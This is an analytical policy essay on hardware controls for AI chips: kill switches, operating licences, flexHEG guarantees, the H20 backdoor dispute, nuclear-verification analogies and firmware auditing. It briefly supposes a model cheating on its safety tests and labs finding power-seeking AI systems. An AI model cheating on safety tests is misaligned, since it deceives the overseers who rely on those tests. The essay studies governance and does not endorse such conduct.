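Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* on 5 August 2025, shortly after Chinese officials summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold in China. In it, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that a built-in switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile states, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He distinguished such switches from software that the owner chooses to use, such as a tool for finding or wiping a lost phone.

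Reber's security argument is strong. A way to shut down thousands of data centres would be a valuable target, and anyone who stole the key could use it as easily as its rightful holder. No public evidence contradicts his claim about what the chips contain. But that claim covers the chips as they are now, and owners have only Nvidia's promise about future firmware.

Some researchers want an off-switch because it would be so powerful. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each AI chip. Each block would independently check for a signed licence, so a thief would have to defeat thousands of checks instead of one. The paper covers both stolen and smuggled chips and emergencies, such as a laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI produces dangerous, power-seeking systems. It mentions that several parties might have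 to agree before a chip could run.

Whoever controlled such a switch could stop a stolen cluster or a reckless training run, but could also shut down a competitor, a cloud company that hosts a government's critics, or every data centre in a country during a trade dispute. A shutdown would also affect hospitals and banks that rent those chips and have no part in the dispute.

Expiring licences shut chips down more slowly than an instant off switch would, which protects owners. Suppose a neocloud has 90,000 chips on 90-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates. If the issuer stops renewing them, about 1,000 chips stop each day, and half the fleet is idle after 45 days. In that time, the owner can go to court or find another issuer. Representative Foster has not said how long the licences in his planned bill would last.

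Key holders could also be given a narrower power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a form of multiparty control in which several key holders must approve the start of a very large training run. They could block the run without being able to switch off a hospital's software. This would require a chip that can detect such a run, which is harder to build than an off-switch.

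### Does a private company check the state?

One argument for leaving the keys with Nvidia is that a company can refuse a government's improper demands, while a government that holds the keys can act without a company's cooperation. Apple, for example, refused to help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone after a US magistrate judge ordered it to in February 2016. Apple would have had to write and sign a weaker version of its operating system, because the phone would only run software signed by Apple. The company prepared to fight the order in court, but the government withdrew in March after somebody else unlocked the phone. As a result, no higher court decided whether the government can force a vendor to sign code.

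Apple had public support from much of its industry, and privacy was part of what it sold. Nvidia is more exposed to government pressure because it needs export licences to sell its best chips in many countries, and officials have wide discretion over granting them. In August 2025, the same month as Reber's statement, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for licences.

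The events of November 2026 give more reason for doubt. Huang had resigned over a personal relationship that raised national-security concerns, and Nvidia had said it would not bring him back. President Trump then pressed for his return, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. The Business Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia followed unprecedented intervention by Trump* (2026) quotes Trump as saying he had spoken to the board "directly and indirectly". According to The New Indian Express' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input* (2026), the company said senior officials had left it confident that his return posed no security risk, but it did not name the officials or reveal what they had told the board.

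There is no sign that anyone asked Nvidia for a favour involving its chips, and the board had its own reason to want Huang back because of the share price. Still, a chief executive who regained the job with the president's help is badly placed to refuse if the president wants an update signed. The company may resist quietly, and it has often lobbied against export controls. That is a reason to include a vendor among several key holders, but a poor reason to make it the only one, particularly since a government could secretly compel it to sign an update and owners would see only a valid signature.

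### The civil-liberties critique

In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, technology-policy researcher Jai Vipra rejects the whole approach, arguing that the controls would be harmful even if they kept data secure and private. Vipra's main fear is function creep, the extension of a tool beyond its original purpose. Vipra gives the example of facial recognition, which police introduce to find missing children and then use for mass surveillance. Effective chip controls would likewise let a government watch or stop any computing it found inconvenient, including the ordinary business of a company it did not favour.

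Vipra also worries about commercial power. Digital locks on films and software have tied customers to one supplier and weakened the idea that buyers own what they pay for. Temporary licences for chips would do the same to a cloud company or a university, in a market that already has very few suppliers. The United States could impose these licences on most of the world by requiring them for export, because all the most advanced AI chips depend on American technology.

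Nobody has yet deployed operating licences for AI chips, so these are mostly analogies, but they are reasonable. Foster's plan to follow location checks with licences shows how controls can expand, although he announced it from the start. The critique is less convincing against a mechanism that can only report information about itself. With location verification, for example, a government learns where a data centre is, which it can often find out anyway.

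*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists similar dangers, including surveillance of legitimate research and politically motivated denial of computing, but recommends spreading control more widely in response. It calls for open standards, so that mechanisms from different vendors work together, and for a limited period of exclusivity, as with drug patents, after which other manufacturers could make compatible modules. Such standards would make it possible to replace a bad key holder, but they wouldn't determine who holds the keys.

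### Safeguards in the flexHEG proposal

The flexHEG researchers accept that a global system for controlling computation could be abused. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie propose several protections, beginning with keeping the technology out of personal devices and using it only to address threats to international security.

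The simplest protection is to build a mechanism that can prove facts about a chip but not block its use. The owner would know what each proof revealed and could refuse to give it, so the mechanism could not be used for secret surveillance. But the right to refuse would offer little protection if a company had to provide the proof to get its next shipment of chips.

If the chips do enforce rules, all members of a small group of approvers, probably major states, would have to sign each change. Updates would expire after a set time, perhaps three months, so nobody could keep running under old rules. In the five-holder example, requiring every signature fails 41% of the time, and here a failure would eventually shut down every chip. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version. But a few approvers could then cheat by agreeing to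 stricter rules in public and secretly extending the old ones for their own data centres. One possible remedy is to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions.

With operating licences, by contrast, a chip could run on a licence from any one of several states and would stop only if they all refused. If there were five independent issuers, each with a 10% chance of refusing unfairly, an honest owner would have a 0.001% chance of being cut off. But a smuggler would need only one corrupt issuer, and if each had a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance of finding at least one would be 41%.

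Region locking leaves less room for favouritism than licences for individual chips. The operator of the landmark servers could choose where chips may run, but could not single out one owner's chips among those in the same place. A "ratchet" would limit the key holder's power further by allowing rules to become looser but never stricter. Its serious drawback is that owners could also decline a security fix that closed a loophole.

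The most ambitious safeguard is a baseline of computing that no update could take away. Small clusters could always run any workload, and any workload the authorities had approved would stay approved. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights.

### Would a trusted mechanism make control easier?

Distrust currently protects chip owners to some extent. Buyers who suspect a hidden backdoor complain or look for another supplier, which makes governments cautious about what they demand. An open mechanism with shared keys would remove much of that suspicion. Governments might then find it easier to agree on strict limits and apply them to nearly every advanced chip in the world. A company that disliked the limits would have no other supplier to turn to, even if the key holders had approved them in a fair vote.

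Aarne and Petrie answer that governments would adopt such a system only if they believed AI to be about as dangerous as nuclear technology, and would then impose some kind of oversight anyway. An open mechanism would at least make that oversight more private and give more countries a say. This argument is persuasive for a real emergency but less so for ordinary politics, because a tool that already exists in every data centre is easy to use for smaller purposes, and the officials who inherit it may not share its designers' fears or restraint.

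The objection means that openness and shared keys are not enough, and that limits on a mechanism's reach must be in place before it becomes universal. The baseline would be the firmest of those limits, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very hard to build into early flexHEGs. The objection doesn't favour a closed mechanism, which could grow in the same way with fewer people watching.

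## Could rival states trust the same mechanism?

The flexHEG safeguards in section 7 depend on major states approving changes together, which they would do only if each of them trusted the device. China has already faced a simpler version of this choice. In July 2025, its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about suspected backdoors in the H20, a data-centre chip the company had designed for Chinese customers and made slow enough to meet US export limits.

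### The H20 dispute

The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia on 31 July. According to the translated notice in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC told the company to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material. The CAC gave no technical evidence. It said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that US experts, whom it did not name, had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. The proposal to track chips was therefore enough to damage trust in the H20, although no one has publicly shown that it contained a tracker.

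A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely fines at no more than 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. In 2023, the CAC reviewed Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and announced less than two months later that it had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

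In August, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, described several ways a backdoor in the H20 could work, which Schneider and Zhang summarise in *H20 Hate From Official China*. Somebody could alter the firmware that starts the chip, set the chip to shut down under certain physical conditions, or hide a flaw in an update to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. The article did not report finding any of these, but a buyer of a closed chip has no good way to rule them out. It also called the H20 outdated and inefficient. It concluded that "we certainly have the option not to buy it", according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025).

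A few days later, Reuters reported that US officials had been secretly putting tracking devices into some shipments of advanced chips. The devices had nothing to do with Nvidia's firmware, but they made China's suspicions seem more plausible.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of its H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the US government began to require licences. The government allowed sales again that summer, but Nvidia sold only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. The company blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors, and nobody knows how much of the fall came from the security warnings. Schneider and Zhang quote a Chinese data-centre operator who said that buying H20s had become "politically incorrect" where domestic chips were available. Switching to domestic chips had real drawbacks, because the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had just delayed a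 model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

Some Chinese buyers apparently still want Nvidia's products. In November 2026, reporters asked China's foreign ministry about a Chinese university that had reportedly obtained several H200s, a more powerful chip, despite US controls. A spokesperson said she was not aware of the case, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

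China does not appear to have responded publicly to Nvidia's decision on 30 November 2026 to require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States. Two weeks earlier, its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the US rule on remote access (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026), and its foreign ministry had called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction" (蔺, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, 2026). Neither complaint was about location checks. But Fleet Intelligence uses communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026), which is close to what the CAC had worried about 16 months before. Operators install the tool themselves, so it is not a backdoor, but Nvidia's decision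 shows how quickly an optional feature can become a condition of supply.

Nvidia could not have settled the matter with evidence. It could have shown the CAC its firmware, if US export law allowed that, but the CAC would still have had to check that the chips matched. Nvidia could also have signed different firmware the next day, and an American court or agency might have forced it to. An open design with shared keys would have dealt with much of this, but not with China's other motives. Schneider and Zhang think that officials responsible for industry wanted more demand for Huawei's chips, while diplomats wanted to avoid treating the return of the H20 as an American concession. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a rival state will distrust a mechanism run by a vendor under another state's law, but much weaker evidence that it would accept an open one.

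### The host and the inspector

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for more than 30 years. If a treaty requires a state to dismantle some of its nuclear warheads, inspectors need to confirm that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead. They could do this by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would also reveal details of the weapon's design, which the host state keeps secret and must not pass to states without nuclear weapons.

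The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a yes or a no. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) sets out what each side needs from it. The host must be sure the device cannot leak secrets, whether by design or through a fault. The inspector must be sure the answer comes from a true measurement and that the host has not added a hidden switch that turns a no into a yes. Each side would like to take the device apart after the inspection, but by then it has handled secret data, so the host has good reason to refuse.

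For AI chips, the host is the company or state that owns them, and the secrets are its models and data. The inspector is whoever wants proof that the owner is following a rule.

In 2007, Britain and Norway began to design an information barrier together. No state with nuclear weapons had collaborated on such research with a state without them before, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). They started with harmless substitutes for plutonium, then built a device that checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed level without revealing the exact ratio. In 2012, they tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. The team used ordinary commercial components and published the circuit diagrams and software. It also wrote the analysis program twice, once in a high-level language and once in code close to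 the processor's own instructions, to learn which version would be easier for both sides to check.

The two governments call the result a research tool and say that using it in a real inspection would be difficult. Their exercises show some of the reasons. In one, at a British nuclear weapons site in 2010, Norwegians played the inspectors. The British hosts would not explain how the warhead containers were built, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals and detector would work. The United States and Britain, allies with more shared experience, also had trouble in an exercise in 2010 and 2011. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the inspecting side had not expected to justify its tests of the equipment, and that the two teams fell into confusion and friction.

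Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust, a belief about another party's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. Two states that trust each other very little can still be confident that they would notice cheating. A compliance mechanism for rival states has to provide confidence, because rivals can't be assumed to trust each other.

### A detector with a 1970s processor

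By 2019, according to Kütt and Glaser, nobody had demonstrated an information barrier that satisfied both host and inspector. They attributed this to the electronics, because modern processors have millions or billions of transistors and neither side can prove to the other that no transistor has a hidden function.

Their own prototype uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its whole circuit and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. Its age is an even better protection against backdoors, because whoever made the chip would have had to plant one decades earlier, for use in an inspection device that nobody had yet designed. The chip also has so little computing power that hiding a second program in it would be very hard.

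The device first measures a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and stores the result as a template. It counts gamma rays in 12 energy bands. For each later object, it compares the count in each band, *M*, with the template's count, *T*, and adds up the differences:

χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*.

If the template has 1,000 counts in a band, a new object with 1,010 counts in that band adds 0.1 to the total, and one with 1,100 adds 10. The prototype accepts an object if the total for all 12 bands is below 100, though the two sides would negotiate this threshold in a real treaty.

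Kütt and Glaser tested small laboratory sources instead of warheads. They measured a cobalt source 150 times, then added a weak caesium source and measured the combination another 150 times. The two sets of results were clearly separate, and each measurement takes two to three minutes. The template is secret, so the device still has to store it safely. The inspector also has to know that the old chip is really old, which Kütt and Glaser suggest checking by X-raying it or dating its parts.

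### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

A 6502 is too slow to supervise an AI chip, and other differences matter as much as speed. Even if it read one byte on each of its million cycles a second, it would have to be 128,000 times faster to keep up with the slowest of the H100's data links described in section 4.

| | Warhead detector | Mechanism in an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use | Minutes, with both sides present | Years, mostly in the owner's building |
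| What it measures | A passive object | A computer that can run any program |
| Result | A yes or no to one fixed question | Many possible claims, and perhaps a block on use |
| Software | Can stay the same for decades | Needs security fixes and new rules |

Updates are the hardest of these for a design based on old, fixed parts. Kütt and Glaser are considering punched cards for their program, so that it is visible to anyone and can't be changed secretly. A flexHEG has to accept new rules as AI changes, so its users must keep trusting the process that approves those rules. A faulty warhead detector can't destroy the warhead, but a flexHEG that enforces rules could disable a country's data centres, so the host has to fear sabotage as well as leaks.

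*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) describes a passive material that records radiation without electronics, so inspections don't depend on trusted circuits. AI has no equivalent, because checking a computation takes another computer.

AI chips are in some ways an easier problem than warheads. Laboratories can inspect a random sample of guarantee processors by destroying them (see section 6), whereas no state would let a rival cut open a warhead. The processor's design also contains no military secrets, so states can publish it. The British and Norwegian practice of designing together from the start would work as well for AI chips as for warheads.

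### Three ways to agree on a design

Aarne and Petrie's *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (2025) sets out the most detailed plan for using AI chips in arms control. It proposes an international body that would choose a flexHEG design, oversee its manufacture and keep a register of chips. States could arrive at a design in three ways.

Rival states could start from an existing open design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. This is the fastest way, and a detailed review could find many flaws, but a suspicious state might still fear a weakness too subtle for reviewers to find. Aarne and Petrie give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for generating random numbers. Many researchers suspect that the National Security Agency planted a weakness in it.

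Rival states could also design the device together from the beginning. Their engineers would have to justify every choice to each other, so a choice with no good reason behind it would stand out. Aarne and Petrie think joint design matters most for the secure enclosure, because mathematicians can prove properties of a processor's logic but can't prove that an enclosure's wall will resist drilling.

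If rivals couldn't work together at all, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor, and the device would compare the two. This is much like the scheme with several manufacturers in section 6. One bloc's enclosure could sit inside the other's. A third country could then rely on the device without trusting either bloc, provided the two did not collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% of the chip's price to 10%, which they consider bearable.

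The blocs could also build enclosures for each other's chips, since each would want an enclosure the other could not break. This would not work for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw in its licensing function might let the bloc that designed it shut down the other's chips.

Aarne and Petrie would also publish the procedures for factory oversight and testing described in section 6. The participating states are the most likely attackers and would know the procedures anyway, so secrecy would mainly stop independent critics from examining them.

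### What states could prove to each other

Companies could use such a device to give rival states the kind of private proof described in section 4. A military laboratory could do the same from a data centre with no outside connection, and only the signed statement would leave the building.

Aarne and Petrie describe a less obvious use. Suppose a model in one country made a sophisticated attempt to cheat on its safety tests. That country's government might want to warn its rivals, but they could suspect a trick to slow them down. A verifiable record of the incident would make the warning much easier to believe.

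States could go further and try to preserve the balance of power between them. They could cap the computing power that goes into any one model, share access to the best models, or give each bloc a veto over the largest training runs. Aarne and Petrie call these ideas radical and speculative. Whichever state was ahead would have to give up the most.

An agreement could rely on verification alone or have the chips enforce its rules. With verification, a state could break the rules at any time, but the others would see that its proofs had stopped or changed and could respond immediately. Enforcement would prevent a state from simply abandoning the rules. But if one state secretly learned to disable the restrictions, it could gain a lead while the other states were still restricted, and it could refuse to sign the update that fixed the flaw. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification to be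 more stable in most cases. Enforcement would be better if a few hours of cheating could give a state a decisive advantage, which they don't consider very plausible at present.

They also use a simple model to ask whether two rival blocs would keep such an agreement. In the version below, today's balance of power is worth 1 to each bloc, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A bloc that values victory at 1.5 and has a 75% chance of winning if it defects first can expect 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 from defecting, which is more than the 1 it gets if both keep the agreement. But if racing also has a probability *c* of ending in catastrophe, the expected value of defecting falls to 1.125 × (1 − *c*), which is less than 1 once *c* is above about 11%.

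| Value of victory | Defector's chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe that deters defection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | None needed |
| 1.5 | 75% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 26% |
| 3 | 75% | 56% |

The second row is close to Aarne and Petrie's conclusion that a perceived risk of about 10% could be enough. The last row shows how much depends on their assumption that governments want victory only moderately more than the present balance. A government that valued victory three times as much as the present balance would race even if it expected a 50% chance of disaster. The decision also depends on the risk that leaders perceive, and they may disagree about it.

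### Chips without the mechanism

At the start of an agreement, nearly all the world's AI chips would lack the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of the chips in data centres, based on manufacturers' sales records, followed by random inspections to check that nobody had gathered unregistered chips into a large cluster. Owners could send some of the chips back to have the mechanism added. Gaming cards could probably stay outside the system, because using them in large enough numbers would be conspicuous.

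The register would also have to cover chip factories and some of their equipment, or a state could make new chips without the mechanism. Intelligence agencies would look for secret data centres, as they have looked for secret nuclear sites.

A government could still hide chips by reporting them lost or stolen. A proof-based system can't distinguish a real theft from a false report. Aarne and Petrie suggest operating licences, which the issuer could refuse to renew for any missing chip. But that would bring back the power to shut chips down, which a system based only on proofs was meant to avoid.

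They accept that no census could prove that a government had no hidden data centre. The aim would be to keep the number of unaccounted-for chips too small to train a leading model. That seems achievable for Nvidia's sales to a few large cloud companies. It would be much harder after years of smuggling. The estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips in section 1 covers only two years, and a Chinese owner who declared such chips would be admitting that they were sold illegally.

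### China's chips, smaller states and export controls

An agreement with China would have to cover Chinese chips, because a mechanism found only in American products would miss the machines Beijing most wants to use. An open design has a clear advantage here because Huawei could build a published guarantee processor into its own products without buying anything from Nvidia or accepting Nvidia's keys.

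International inspectors would then need access to the factories of SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's AI chips. The United States restricts exports to both companies, so the visits would be politically awkward for both sides. China might suspect the inspectors of gathering intelligence about its manufacturing, and they might learn something useful even if they tried not to. The British hosts in 2010 had the same worry about their own site.

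Most countries make no advanced chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one vote on changes to the rules, so that together they could block a change. They would have less power over supply. The November rule already makes five of them depend on US licences for advanced chips (see section 3). If the two main blocs agreed on strict rules for everyone else, a country such as Malaysia could inspect the whole design but would have nowhere else to buy chips. The two-processor scheme's protection against collusion would also fail, because the blocs would be cooperating openly.

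Smaller states would gain some influence by taking part in the research before the rules were fixed. At a 2011 workshop held by Britain and Norway, some delegates thought that no inspection system would be credible internationally unless states without nuclear weapons were involved. A laboratory in Norway or Singapore that tested sample processors could play a similar part for AI chips.

US export policy is the most difficult obstacle. Britain and Norway both wanted their inspections to succeed, but the US wants location checks mainly to keep advanced chips out of China. China therefore has a strong reason to want the checks to fail, however trustworthy the design. Publishing the firmware would prove that a chip does nothing except report its location, but China objects to the reporting itself.

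A shared mechanism would work only if both sides agreed on its purpose, such as avoiding the loss of control over a powerful AI system. Aarne and Petrie say that a mechanism for one country's export controls does not need international trust, though trust would help trade. That is true of the controls themselves, but if the United States enforced them on China and later used the same device to verify a treaty between the two countries, Chinese officials would have reason to distrust it. Using separate keys and firmware for the two purposes would help, as would verifying the treaty's least threatening claims first.

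### Working together and neutral ground

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Chinese engineers would probably have to help design these tools for China to accept them. If they instead received a finished American device, even a fully published one, they would be looking for a flaw in somebody else's work, which is the weaker of the two positions that Aarne and Petrie describe.

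US export rules on unpublished chip designs would restrict joint design (see section 4). The teams could avoid much of this restriction by working in public and publishing each draft, which would also let third countries follow the reasoning. Tests of secure enclosures would be harder to share, because a detailed account of how to break an enclosure would help any attacker.

A neutral country could host the parts of the system that neither rival would leave to the other, such as the laboratory that tests sample chips, the register and the servers for location checks. The servers would still have to be spread widely, since no one could use a single server in Switzerland to tell whether a chip was in Shanghai or Tokyo. Neutral hosting would make it harder for either rival to seize the records or tamper with the tests, but the host could still come under pressure, particularly if its data centres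 depended on American chips. Chinese and American staff could work side by side in the laboratory and publish separate results, so that the rivals would rely less on the host's honesty.

Aarne and Petrie also consider moving all the most advanced AI development into one international project. Its members could use flexHEGs to check that nobody was running a rival project elsewhere, though they would not need them to monitor each other within the project. Aarne and Petrie call such a project "a significant political ask" and suggest that it might grow out of smaller arrangements for sharing models. As a much more modest first step, two rival developers could use a small number of trusted chips to run the same safety tests on their finished models and show each other the results, without changing their training clusters.

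## Who can audit the mechanism, and who answers when it fails or is misused?

Governments, customers and rival developers that depend on a compliance mechanism will mostly rely on an auditor's report, because few of them will read the mechanism's code or examine its chips under a microscope. The report's value depends on who chose the auditor, what the auditor saw and how much of the result others can read. Companies and governments already audit security products in four ways that might suit AI chips.

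| Type of audit | Who sees the code | Who pays | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public review of an open design | Anyone | The reviewers themselves, or a company that hires them | The design and, at best, the full review |
| Common Criteria | A licensed laboratory and a certification body | The vendor | A certificate and a summary report |
| SAFE, a programme for firmware reviews | A reviewer that the vendor chooses | The vendor | A short report, if the vendor agrees |
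| A centre under state supervision | Vetted staff | The vendor, in the British case | An annual report on the findings |

### Public review

Anyone may read an open design, but a thorough review usually costs money. Two consultants from the security company NCC Group (2023) spent 30 person-days reviewing the permanent boot program and firmware of the Caliptra root of trust. They then tested the Caliptra team's fixes, found one more flaw, and confirmed within the week that the team had fixed everything. NCC Group published the full report, so a sceptic can see what the consultants examined and for how long, and can repeat the work on the same code.

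Open projects still keep some flaws secret for a while. OpenPRoT, an open-source firmware project, asks people who find a flaw to report it privately, and gives early warning to product makers that have registered for alerts. This is sensible because announcing a flaw before there is a fix helps attackers. But a cloud company that only uses the chips would have to wait for its supplier to pass on the warning.

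### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is the international scheme whose evaluations missed the EUCLEAK flaw (see section 5). The vendor submits a "security target", a document listing the security features the product is supposed to have. A laboratory tests the product against it, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets the rules for the EU's version. The vendor must give the laboratory all the information it needs, including source code where necessary, with safeguards against leaks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes each certificate, its status and a summary report.

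The vendor can write the target, which is a serious weakness for a compliance mechanism. The vendor might claim in the target that nobody can forge a location reply, but leave out who else receives the location. The chip could then pass while sending its owner's data to a third party. A regulator could prevent this by having experts write one standard target for all such mechanisms, which the EU scheme allows.

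The EU rules also require every product sold under a certificate to be "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory tested, and the vendor has to keep a specimen. An inspector could later compare a customer's chip with that specimen. If somebody finds a significant flaw that the vendor can't fix, the certification body has to withdraw the certificate. The chips keep working, so a government that relied on them would have to decide whether to keep accepting the chips' reports.

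Nvidia already uses Common Criteria for some of its products. *Certification Report NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (Brown, 2026) describes the evaluation of software that runs several operating systems side by side in a car. Nvidia developed the software and sponsored the evaluation. The laboratory repeated Nvidia's own tests, then spent three weeks trying to break the software, including one week looking for hidden functions. It found nothing exploitable. The detailed technical report is confidential, and the result applies to only one version of the software. The public report still contains an instruction from its template, a minor error but a surprising one in a document meant to show careful checking.

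Nvidia's H100 also has a US government validation for its cryptography, FIPS 140-3 at Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, a consultancy that worked with Nvidia on the validation. Testing a chip's cryptography is useful, but it doesn't show how the vendor's location service will use the results.

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) explains why this kind of gap matters. IBM's 4758, a secure processor for banks, had the highest FIPS rating for its hardware. The evaluation did not cover the banking software that ran on it, and a flaw in that software let an attacker extract the keys without touching the hardware. The paper also criticises the way vendors choose and pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, since a vendor will prefer one that asks few questions. Governments can revoke a poor laboratory's licence,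 but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case where one had. Laboratories with high standards complained that they lost business.

### Firmware reviews under SAFE

The Open Compute Project started SAFE, a security review program, in 2023, partly so that cloud companies would not each have to commission a review of the same device. According to the project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), the vendor picks an approved reviewer, who reads the source code of the permanent boot program and the firmware. The vendor fixes the vulnerabilities it can. The reviewer then checks the fixes and signs a short report that lists the vulnerabilities and includes the firmware's hash. Customers can use the hash to check that the firmware on their chips is the version the reviewer read.

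A basic review covers the code and architecture. A deeper review also covers the boundaries between components, and a still deeper one adds resistance to physical attack, which a compliance mechanism would need. Reviewers serve a one-year trial period. They cannot be controlled by a company they audit or affiliated with a firm that sells vulnerabilities.

The vendor has much control over what becomes public. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that the reviewer publishes nothing unless the vendor asks, although the reviewer can refuse to issue a report if the vendor withheld too much information. The vendor usually keeps the detailed report confidential and can delay publication, typically for up to 90 days, while it fixes serious flaws. A SAFE review does not give a pass or fail result. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data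 Center Security Picture* describes a companion set of requirements, SOLID, that lets a reviewer confirm that a product meets a standard.

SAFE reviewers are also supposed to describe sensitive functions such as remote command and control, which would presumably include any means of shutting down a chip. But the short public report only has to list vulnerabilities, and a location lock that works as the vendor intended isn't one. Firmware that can disable a data centre could therefore get a clean public report. Reviewers of compliance mechanisms should publish the list of sensitive functions too.

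Vendors also release some findings outside such programmes. In a May bulletin, AMD (2026) listed flaws in its graphics and data-centre chips that audits and outside reports had uncovered. One flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, could let one customer's virtual machine read or change another's data. Customers can learn from such a list what to patch, but it is a poor guide to how thorough the audits were.

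### Britain's Huawei centre

A state that distrusts a vendor may want its own people to read the closed code. Britain arranged this with Huawei, which makes telephone-network equipment as well as AI chips. Under their agreement, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the roughly 40 staff had to pass the same security vetting as members of Britain's intelligence services.

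An oversight board has supervised the centre since 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Each year, the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. When the centre's staff found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases, including one in 2019, they delayed giving Huawei the full details so that Britain could protect its networks first.

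The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* covers the centre's work in 2019, when it evaluated 42 products. Its staff found many serious flaws and evidence that Huawei's programmers were ignoring the company's own coding rules. When Huawei repaired one dangerous set of flaws, it added a command that switched off other protections. The board said it could give "only limited assurance" about long-term security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects, which looked like poor engineering.

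The centre was good at finding flaws, but for years it couldn't show that the code it read was the code in British networks. It first tried to match the two in 2011 and failed because Huawei's headquarters had sent only part of the source code. Huawei promised the full code and build tools in December 2016. The centre had matched one product by the time of the board's previous report, and eight product builds by the end of 2019. Huawei also supplied different versions to different customers, so the staff had to examine separate code for each. For example, it supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four phone companies.

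American sanctions probably influenced Britain's decision to remove Huawei from its 5G networks more than the centre's findings did. In May 2020, the United States tightened its restrictions on Huawei's use of American technology, and the NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance about some products. On 14 July, the government announced that phone companies would have to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by 2027 (HCSEC Oversight Board, *Annual Report 2021*, 2021). The sanctions also covered the centre itself, which had trouble getting testing tools until Huawei moved it into a separate company.

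A German or Malaysian centre that read Nvidia's firmware would have similar problems. It would need the vendor's cooperation and, for unpublished chip designs, possibly a US export licence. Even in Britain, a contractual matter limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine in 2020, and Huawei was late in renewing the letter that gave the British centre's director authority over staff and money.

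### Reproducible builds

The centre's matching problem is much easier if the vendor prepares for it. Compiling turns source code into a binary, the file that a chip actually runs. Two people who compile the same code often get different binaries, for example because the compiler has recorded the time or the name of a folder. A reproducible build removes those differences:

1. The vendor specifies the exact compiler and settings, and replaces changing details, such as the date, with fixed ones.
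2. It gives auditors the source code and these instructions.
3. Each auditor compiles the code on its own computer.
4. The auditor sets aside the vendor's signature, which nobody else can produce, and compares the rest of the released firmware with its own copy, bit for bit.
5. The auditor compares the firmware's hash with the measurement in a chip's attestation.

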